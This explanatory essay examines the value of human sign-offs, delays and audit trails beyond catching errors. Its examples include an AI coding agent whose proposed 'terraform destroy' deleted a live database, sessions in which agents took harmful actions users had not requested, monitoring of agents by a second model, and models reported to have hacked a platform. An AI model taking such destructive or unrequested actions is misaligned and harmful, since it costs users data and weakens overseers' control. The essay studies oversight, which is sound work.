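# Benefits of human checkpoints beyond catching errors

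## What a sign-off without real review is

A human checkpoint is a point where a process stops until a person acts. Laws, professional rules and company policies add checkpoints to automated systems, so that a clinician confirms a computer's diagnosis, or a programmer permits an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself) to run a command. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. The usual reason for such rules is to catch errors, yet people at checkpoints often approve with little or no review. Their approval might still reduce risk in other ways, because it causes delay, leaves a record, ties a name to the decision, may discourage deliberate misuse, and gives someone an occasion to refuse or raise an alarm.

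A case from early 2026 shows how an approval can be empty even when the person giving it is competent. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data engineering courses, was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to set up a second website from a new laptop. The setup used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure based on a "state file" listing what already exists. Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave the live site alone. Then he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. When the agent proposed running a single command, `terraform destroy`, instead of deleting items one by one, he thought this sensible, as he recounts in Rootly's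 interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The command deleted the live database and its attached backups. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Amazon, which hosted the site, had a hidden copy, and Grigorev got his data back about a day later.

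Alexey Grigorev had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so he agreed to a proposal in conversation instead of clicking a button. A prompt would probably not have helped. When a reader asked whether the loss would still have happened with an automatic stop before sensitive operations, he replied "Most likely". He explained that he had watched the agent run the command and "was fine with it" because he did not know that the state file had changed.

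### Four tests of a real review

A sign-off is a person's recorded approval at a checkpoint. A review is substantive when the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to find a fault and stop the action. A sign-off without substantive review is called a non-substantive sign-off, or a rubber stamp.

The four conditions are slightly reworded from *Humans in the Loop* (2023), in which the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that it is fair to hold a person responsible for an automated system's decision if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. The conditions work equally well as a test of whether a review could have found anything.

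Time means enough time to review each item at the rate items arrive. An engineer who has an hour to review two hundred designs can't examine each one as closely as an engineer who has an hour for one. AI agents make this problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents generate intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them. Information means the facts a reviewer needs to tell a sound item from a faulty one, in a form the reviewer can take in. Grigorev teaches Terraform and had every right to say no, but he lacked one fact about one file.

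Skill is the ability to recognise the fault once the reviewer has the facts, and it can decay. Mitchell and colleagues return to the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when they have to step in. Authority means that a refusal takes effect. European law goes some way towards requiring this. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that Articles 14 and 26(2) of the Act require a hospital to assign qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, and to give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

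Authority to stop an action is narrower than authority to change it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the mathematics of computation to sort arrangements by how much the person's input can alter the result. It calls the arrangement "trivial monitoring" when the person can only halt the process or let it finish, as when a driver can take or ignore a single suggested route. A driver who picks among several routes performs an "endpoint action", and one who answers the planner's questions along the way is in "involved interaction". Most sign-offs are trivial monitoring. "Trivial" describes the person's part in the computation, and the power to halt can still matter a great deal for safety. That power is enough to pass the test of authority here.

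Meeting all four conditions makes a substantive review possible. It does not make one happen, because the person still has to look.

### Why a high approval rate does not settle the matter

Critics of sign-offs often cite the approval rate, the share of all items that the reviewer approves. The number that matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of faulty or dangerous items that the reviewer stops. Let *p* be the share of items that are faulty, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of sound items that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

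approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can catch very different shares of the faults. Suppose that 3% of items are faulty. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of items at random, without reading them, also approves 97% but catches only 3% of the faults. If we know how common faults are, the approval rate does limit how high the catch rate can be, because a reviewer can't catch more faults than the number of items they refuse. With 10% of items faulty, a reviewer who approves 97% catches at most 30% of the faults. But at most checkpoints nobody knows how common faults are. The same arithmetic applies to judges in Utah, who grant nearly all the search warrants that police request.

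To measure a catch rate, someone has to plant faults and count how many the reviewers stop.

### The Claude Code study

Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally asked the user's permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that most individual and team users would instead start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model examines each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change.

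In ordinary use, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent showed them. These were broadly the same people using the same product, which suggests that the form and frequency of the request matter, and that users will push back on something they have reason to read. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or a rejected plan may often be a request for changes. A rejection rate has the same weakness as an approval rate. Many users had also removed the checkpoint themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules permitting shell commands, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

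In the experiment, an outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were in a study and being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ever ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. The automated check's block rate did not change with session length.

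Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check had let through. Together, the two would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. In this test, adding an inattentive human behind a good filter improved detection very little, even less than the 13.6% would suggest, because testers mostly caught what the filter also caught.

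The testers behind these figures were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with a live database. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to swap in the command, so people who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. The steep drop from 17% to 5% is suggestive, but it does not establish a general effect of fatigue.

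Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It sells the agent, and the article, which announces a change of default, reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code contributions. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is relevant to the choice of comparison. The study compares the automated check with people who click through prompts, and provides little evidence about people who read them. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is franker about this. It reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and calls the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August article still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

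The August article also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those under manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the same conclusion as the experiment but is weaker evidence, because a model did the grading, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work.

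The earlier post calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Mitchell and colleagues, who have no stake in Claude Code, describe the same pattern and add a reason for it. An agent's user wants the task finished but is also supposed to inspect the work, so each prompt interrupts the task for an inspection. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't report a catch rate of its own.

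### Physicians and a failing diagnostic system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then deliberately degraded it. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its recommendations were right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings.

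As the system became less accurate, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed changes in it.

Half the participants had to commit to their own classification before they saw the system's. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is a popular remedy for rubber-stamping, but it did not help. In the last block, this group scored 52% against the other group's 65%. Their unaided answers did not get worse over the session, but they became less confident in them, and many gave up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. In every block after the first, people with the system did worse than people without it.

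This failure is usually called automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence or their own judgement contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in a 1996 definition quoted by Schlicker and colleagues, described it as the use of automated advice "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". The effect long predates modern AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

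The same mammogram figures also mean that the physicians overruled the system in more than half of those cases. The heart-sound results are similar. In the last block, the system was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override. The physicians answered correctly 58% of the time, while guessing at random would have given 50%. They caught many individual errors, but most of them didn't notice that the system was broken.

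These rates are far above the 13.6% in the Claude Code test. The studies differ in almost every way, but one difference that seems likely to matter is that the physicians had to produce an answer for each case, whereas the testers only had to let a command pass, which takes less thought. The physician study is also limited by its laboratory setting, with no patients and no other clinical information. The decline was rapid and always ran in the same order, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of the bad recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

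### What the person is there to do

A reviewer who catches few errors has failed only if the job was to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that rule-makers may have in mind when they require a "human in the loop", and complain that rule-makers rarely say which one they mean. The table lists these roles alongside the five benefits examined here.

| Role | Purpose | Corresponding benefit |
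|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and bad fits to a particular case | None; this is error-catching itself |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Occasion to refuse, in part |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Records, if the reasons go on file |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected as persons | None |
| Accountability | Make someone liable or answerable | Named accountability |
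| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | None; a likely source of false assurance |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Delay |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | None |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | None |

The friction role closely matches delay, and the accountability role closely matches accountability. Records correspond only loosely to the justificatory role, because a bare signature with a date is a record but gives no reasons. Deterrence has no row of its own, and neither does the occasion to report a concern, which differs from pulling the emergency brake. The gap exists because Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and their roles describe what that individual adds to the decision. Deterrence works earlier, on people who never submit a request because they expect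 someone to see it. This is upstream filtering, the effect of a checkpoint on what people submit, withdraw or never attempt, and counting approvals and refusals at the checkpoint won't reveal it.

Each role in the typology requires something different. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the outcome, while a person who is there to justify a decision needs insight into it but no power over it. Someone who is there only to take the blame may not need power either. So a sign-off can fail all four tests of substantive review and still serve some other function, good or bad. The stand-in role is the worrying one, because it provides only the appearance that someone has checked. Ben Green makes a similar complaint, that oversight rules lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms.

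### Catching little and catching nothing

The evidence suggests that empty sign-offs catch little, but more than nothing. Testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and physicians overrode more than half of the wrong recommendations put to them. Late in a session, the testers still stopped 5% of dangerous commands. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, most of them presumably harmless, so a tired reviewer's refusals may be barely better than chance, though the comparison is rough because the 5% comes from paid testers and the 3% from real users. A sign-off catches nothing at all only in special cases, such as when the signer has no power to refuse or when no information available to the signer could reveal the fault. Grigorev's approval was not one of these cases, because he had the power to refuse and could have found the old state file in the working folder had he looked before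 agreeing.

When the potential harm is large, such as the loss of a company's data, a one-in-seven chance of stopping the action is worth a few seconds of someone's time. It is worth much less if an automated check already covers the same actions, because the person then adds only the catches that the check misses. In Anthropic's test, there were six of these.

Against any benefit stands false assurance: confidence in a checkpoint beyond the protection it gives, which leads people to take more risk or to drop other safeguards. For each item that passes through a checkpoint, let *H* be the average harm that a dangerous item does if it gets through, *B* the harm that the five other benefits prevent, *F* the harm that false assurance adds, and *K* the cost of the person's time and of waiting. The checkpoint is worth having, compared with the same process without it, if

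*pcH* + *B* > *F* + *K*.

Most of the dispute over human oversight concerns the first term and how to raise *c*. The question here is whether *B* is real when *c* is small and likely to stay small, how large *B* is for each of the five benefits, and in which settings it exceeds *F* and *K* even when the errors the reviewer catches add little or nothing.

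## Delay as a safeguard

A person who approves a request without reading it still delays it, whether by a second or a week. Crootof and colleagues base the friction role on this delay. Many harms come from the speed of algorithms, so human slowness can be useful even where human judgement adds nothing.

Delay can reduce risk in three ways. It can let an impulse to do harm pass. It can let new information arrive while there is still time to stop. And it can cap how many actions happen per hour, which limits the damage a faulty process does before anyone shuts it down. The first and third can work even if the person signing off pays no attention, but new information helps only if someone notices it and acts on it.

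### Slowing machines down

The box that asks web users to confirm "I am not a robot" is a familiar piece of friction that keeps programs from completing transactions by themselves. Crootof and colleagues also discuss high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, and suggest that regulators could reduce its risks by requiring a person to approve each trade. They draw on *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), in which the law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle use the title phrase to describe slowness that designers add on purpose.

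Speed alone can do harm. Suppose a dealer has offered to sell a share for $10.00, and news makes it worth $10.05. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer, but a faster firm buys at the old price first. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* argues that this kind of trading diverts profit from the people who produced the information. The proposed remedy is a very short delay on the incoming purchase but not on the withdrawal. UNSW BusinessThink's *How speed bumps are curbing high frequency traders* describes a related delay already in use at IEX, a trading venue set up by Brad Katsuyama, a New York broker who kept losing trades to faster firms. IEX slows trades by 0.35 milliseconds, which was long enough to stop the fast firms from getting in ahead.

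The 0.35-millisecond delay works because it removes the advantage of being first, not because anyone reviews the trade in that time. Human approval would be far cruder. A person who took 3.5 seconds over each trade would delay it ten thousand times as long, which would end high-frequency trading.

Sign-offs also limit how fast an agent can act. If each approval takes *s* seconds, one person can approve at most 3,600/*s* actions an hour. Suppose an agent could send one faulty email per second, but the user needs ten seconds to click through each prompt. If a recipient complains after 20 minutes and the user stops the agent, it will have sent 120 faulty emails instead of the 1,200 it could have sent without sign-offs. The sign-offs prevented 90% of the faulty emails even though the user didn't catch any errors while approving them.

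The cap does not prevent harm that takes a single action. Alexey Grigorev lost his database to one command, and a limit of one command per hour would not have saved it. The cap also stops applying once the user writes a standing rule that approves commands in advance, as many Claude Code users had done.

Anthropic's change of default gives a rough idea of how often permission prompts had stopped Claude. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. The figure doesn't include how long each interruption lasted, so it can't be converted into actions per hour. In one of the article's examples, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m., and in the morning he found three proposed code changes. With prompts on, the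 agent would probably have spent most of the night waiting for him. That wait would have delayed the work, but it would also have kept the agent from doing damage while nobody was watching.

The article is promotional, and Anthropic presumably chose customers who liked the product, so it is more significant that some of them keep the prompts for certain work. An engineer at the software company Gusto returns to checking each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer does the same before an agent's comments on code reach his colleagues. Both keep the delay where an action is hard to undo, and both say they use it to check what the agent is doing.

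### Waiting periods for guns

The best-studied waits that require little or no review are waiting periods for handguns. In some American states, a buyer must wait several days between starting a purchase and taking the gun home. The law doesn't change who may own one. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in state waiting-period law since 1970 to estimate that the laws reduce gun homicides by roughly 17%. A 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on only some states provides further support. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports that the existing laws prevent about 750 gun homicides a year, and that another 910 would be prevented if every state had one. The paper also found that waiting periods reduce suicides by up to 11%.

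Later estimates are much weaker. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated the ratio of death rates from the fifth year after a law took effect to what they would have been without it. For waiting periods, the ratio was 0.99 for gun homicides (95% range 0.87 to 1.14), 0.98 for gun suicides (0.91 to 1.06), and 0.95 for all gun deaths. The estimated probability that the laws reduce deaths was 86% for all gun deaths but 53% for gun homicides. A 17% reduction would be a ratio of 0.83, which is outside the later study's range for homicides, so the two studies disagree about homicides.

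The evidence on suicide has held up somewhat better. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a paper on statistical methods, cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* also reports that waiting periods may reduce firearm suicides, though evidence for an effect on homicides is limited, and that waits of two to seven days appear to work best. These findings make sense if suicidal crises often pass within days. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* notes that attempts with a firearm have the highest fatality rate, so a few days without access to one could save a person's life.

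Nobody is sure how the waits work, though. Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* reports that most researchers credit the time buyers get to reconsider, but that the opportunity to commit some crimes may also pass. The wait also gives police a chance to check whether someone is buying for a person who is barred from owning a gun, so even this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of delay. At most, it supports the claim that a wait of days can save some lives with little or no review, probably by preventing suicides more than homicides.

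### Why cooling-off rights do less

Consumer law gives some buyers a different kind of wait. An American who buys from a door-to-door seller usually has three business days to cancel. The law professor Jeff Sovern reported in 2014 that consumers rarely use such rights. The rights could still be useful, just as a reviewer who approves almost everything could be. Most buyers may have nothing to regret, and sellers may push less hard when they know that a buyer can back out. Still, if many people bought on impulse and changed their minds within three days, cancellations should be more common.

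The biggest difference from the gun laws is that a consumer who does nothing keeps the goods and the debt, while a gun buyer who does nothing doesn't get the gun. To cancel, the consumer has to read a notice and contact the seller. The motives differ too. Despair and rage often fade by themselves, but someone who has just been talked into buying new windows may stay persuaded until the bill arrives.

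A sign-off is like the waiting period for guns in that the process stays stopped until a person acts. Some automated systems instead proceed after a set time unless somebody objects. These systems are like the cooling-off right, and judging by Sovern's evidence, an organisation should expect few objections.

The comparison with guns ends here for most AI agents' actions, because a program has no anger to get over and the person instructing it is usually just in a hurry. State waiting periods for guns last 3 to 14 days, whereas someone who clicks through a permission prompt pauses for a few seconds, which is unlikely to change their mind. Waiting for an impulse to pass is more promising when a person intends harm and has to wait days for access to a tool.

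### When a wait pays for itself

The value of a delay meant to let new information arrive depends on who examines that information. For example, a timer can make police wait for a warrant without ensuring that the judge reads the application.

Suppose that a wait lasts *d* days and costs *k* per day. Let *q* be the chance that, during the wait, a disqualifying fact surfaces and someone acts on it, and let *L* be the loss this averts. The wait pays for itself if

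*qL* > *kd*.

Suppose a company waits three days before launching a product, at a cost of 50,000 a day, or 150,000 in all. There is a 2% chance that a fact surfaces during the wait and someone acts on it, which averts a loss of 10 million. The expected benefit is 200,000, so the expected net gain is 50,000. If nobody is looking for such facts, the chance might fall to 0.5%, because a few are too obvious to miss. The expected benefit is then 50,000, for an expected net loss of 100,000. The wait breaks even when the chance is 1.5%.

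The same numbers help set the length of the wait. Each extra day costs 50,000, so it has to add at least half a percentage point to *q*. Bad news about a new product tends to come early. If the 2% consists of 1.2% on the first day, 0.6% on the second and 0.2% on the third, the company should wait only two days, which gains it 80,000 instead of the 50,000 from waiting three. A long wait that nobody uses is the worst option, because each extra day adds to the cost without raising *q*.

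In the inequality for checkpoints as a whole, *qL* is part of the benefits *B*, and *kd* is part of the cost *K*. A non-substantive sign-off can still provide *qL* if someone other than the signer is looking, such as a security team that gets the same notice, though the signer then contributes only the delay.

### Anthropic's two delays

AI companies have begun to impose delays on themselves. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He announced two delays that work quite differently.

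The smaller-sounding measure is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, though he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

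This wait limits the pace of model generations. If a generation takes *g* days to build and the wait adds *w* days, the pace falls to *g*/(*g* + *w*) of its original value. A 14-day wait slows a six-month cycle by about 7%, but if AI shortened the cycle to four weeks, the same wait would slow it by a third. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is when a speed limit matters most. The formula gives an upper limit on the slowdown, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

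Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar calculation and finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations separate current models from one that Anthropic can no longer control, then six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and he thinks six may be a gross overestimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, views the idea more favorably. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the longer estimates generously assume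 that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

In the other delay, Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's group estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay. A run that starts six weeks late can use the better methods developed in that time, which makes up for most of the delay.

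*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later, as forecast, Anthropic may not lose much ground in the race either, although its product launches may slip.

So the value of the training delay depends on what Anthropic does with the time. Amodei says the purposes are to protect the model's weights better (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.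 Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect models from theft. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished one round of pretraining might have spent those weeks refining the result anyway. It is hard to tell from the outside, but the transfer of senior staff is the best evidence that the delay is real, because it takes them away from capabilities work and would be an odd thing to do just for show.

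Anthropic has also held back models without naming a date. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improve. The company also limited one model's internal use while it continued testing. A wait like this ends when someone has evidence that a condition holds, whereas a 14-day wait ends even if nobody has checked. The weakness is that someone has to judge whether the developer has met the condition. Lifland thinks that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Amodei is open to both but favours conditions, because they reward companies for building safer models.

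### Thirty days of government access

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The access is meant to provide information, so the calculation above applies. The value of the wait depends on whether government testers can find something in 30 days that the developer missed, and whether anyone then acts on it.

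The second half is weak on paper because the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has other tools. That same June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Government access may also add less than 30 days of delay. If the developer would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway, the access adds little or none, and even a small chance of a useful finding is worth having.

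### What else has to wait

A delay that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from people who would use it well, such as hospital staff and those who patch software. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones, and expects large benefits in medicine and science.

These losses belong in *k*, and they can make a wait that seemed worthwhile a net loss. Suppose that, in the illustrative case, each day of waiting also costs people outside the company 20,000 in forgone benefits. Three days now cost 210,000 and the 2% chance is worth 200,000, so a wait that looked profitable to the company loses 10,000 overall. By this measure, a company that counts only its own costs will tend to wait too long. But it will tend to wait too briefly if most of the harm it might prevent would fall on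 outsiders, and that seems the larger error for frontier models.

How much the objection matters depends on what has to wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research to make future models more capable. A doctor or a security team could use the new model in the meantime, so the wait does little direct harm to beneficial uses, although it also delays the benefits of later models. Pausing general release holds up more beneficial uses. Developers can reduce that harm by giving defenders access first, so that they get a head start during the delay.

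Defenders need time as well as tools, which answers part of the objection. OpenAI paused its training after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that developers may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. A delay helps defenders only if people use it to fix things.

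The objection is hardest to answer when a rival is about to release an equally capable model. Attackers will then get the capability when the rival releases its model, so the delay mainly deprives the company's own users of a tool. Even with leading developers only months apart, better security or testing can still make it worthwhile for one company to wait days or weeks. A wait of many months would require rivals to wait too, and Lifland argues that making the risk very low would take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

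## The records that a sign-off leaves

Unlike a waiting period, an approval leaves an audit trail, which is a lasting record of who approved what, when and on what information. This record can reduce risk even if the approver paid no attention, because investigators can use it to end a harmful practice, compensate the victims or change the rules for future cases.

Investigators use audit trails to reconstruct what happened, such as which command deleted a database, and to prove what a particular person knew, which often decides whether a mistake was innocent. They also search the trails for specific false statements. It is much easier to prove that an employee swore to know the facts of a loan without ever having opened the file than to prosecute a bank for being careless with people's homes.

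### What a click records

A click on "approve" records an account, a time and an item. It usually doesn't record whether the person looked at the item or what they understood. The person also makes no factual claim that an investigator could show to be false.

In a sworn statement with reasons, the signer sets out facts, explains how they know them, and accepts a penalty for lying. An investigator can compare each fact with other evidence. A signed form letter implies that the signer judged the case but gives few facts to check.

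| Record | What happened | What the person knew | What could be proved false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Item, time and account | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Signed form letter | The same, plus a conclusion | Little | The implied claim that the signer judged the case |
| Sworn statement with reasons | The same, plus the grounds | What the signer claims to know, and how | Each stated fact |

Alexey Grigorev's lost database illustrates the difference. A click on a permission prompt would have recorded that he approved `terraform destroy` at a certain minute, but not that he was unaware of the changed state file. If the prompt had first required him to type what he expected the command to delete, the record would have shown his misunderstanding, and he might have noticed it himself.

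Even without a human checkpoint, software can do most of the work of reconstructing a decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage" for AI agents. This auditable chain runs from the source data through the model's inference and recommendation to the decision, the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. A human sign-off can add evidence of what a person knew and vouched for, but a click alone adds very little such evidence.

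### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody checked

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. The mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, may file an affidavit in which an employee swears to the facts of the debt. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* describes allegations that employees of large servicers signed such affidavits without personal knowledge of the facts, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

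An affidavit of this kind can be false even if the borrower has stopped paying, because the signer falsely claims to know it. Signing without checking was therefore itself a violation, whereas approval without review is normally hard to punish because nobody can point to a rule it broke.

Someone still had to ask the signers what they had actually done, because the affidavits alone did not reveal it. State and federal investigations began in late 2010 and early 2011, after sworn statements by servicers' employees and other evidence surfaced in foreclosure lawsuits.

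The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* announced the 2012 settlement between the federal government, 49 state attorneys general and the five largest mortgage servicers: Bank of America, J.P. Morgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally. The companies agreed to provide $20 billion in relief to homeowners and pay $5 billion in cash, about $1.5 billion of it for people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011. An independent monitor would check their compliance, and they could be fined up to $1 million per violation and up to $5 million for some repeat violations.

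The $25 billion settlement covered more than unread signatures. The official announcement, archived by The American Presidency Project, lists "robo-signed" affidavits among several kinds of violation, including deceptive practices. The terms for Bank of America, published by the Justice Department, do address the signatures directly by holding the servicer responsible for the factual assertions in its affidavits and other sworn statements.

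The companies paid the settlement, which imposed no penalty on the employees who had signed. It covered civil violations and left prosecutors free to bring criminal cases. In 2013, a federal judge sentenced one executive, Lorraine Brown, the former president of the document-processing company DocX, to five years in prison. Her offence was more serious than signing documents unread, because she had employees sign other people's names. The false statements that ordinary robo-signers left on record served mostly as evidence against their employers.

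### Cigna's batch denials

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by one of its medical directors, his insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 how Cigna had produced such letters.

Cigna kept a list, called PxDx, of the procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. A computer flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000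 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

The denial letter was the official record of the sign-off, and it made the practice look like ordinary medical review. Reporters learned otherwise from former Cigna employees and from internal records, including monthly scorecards that counted each doctor's cases to track how quickly they worked. The reporters used these counts to show how little the doctors could have read.

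Van Terheyden's appeal shows why stated reasons are useful. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He could at least dispute that reason, because he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Cigna (2025) also denies, in its answer to a lawsuit by patients, that PxDx is an "algorithm" or that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

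That lawsuit has so far produced one important ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge considered insurance plans that promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors made the denials. The judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they could not even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna had done what they alleged.

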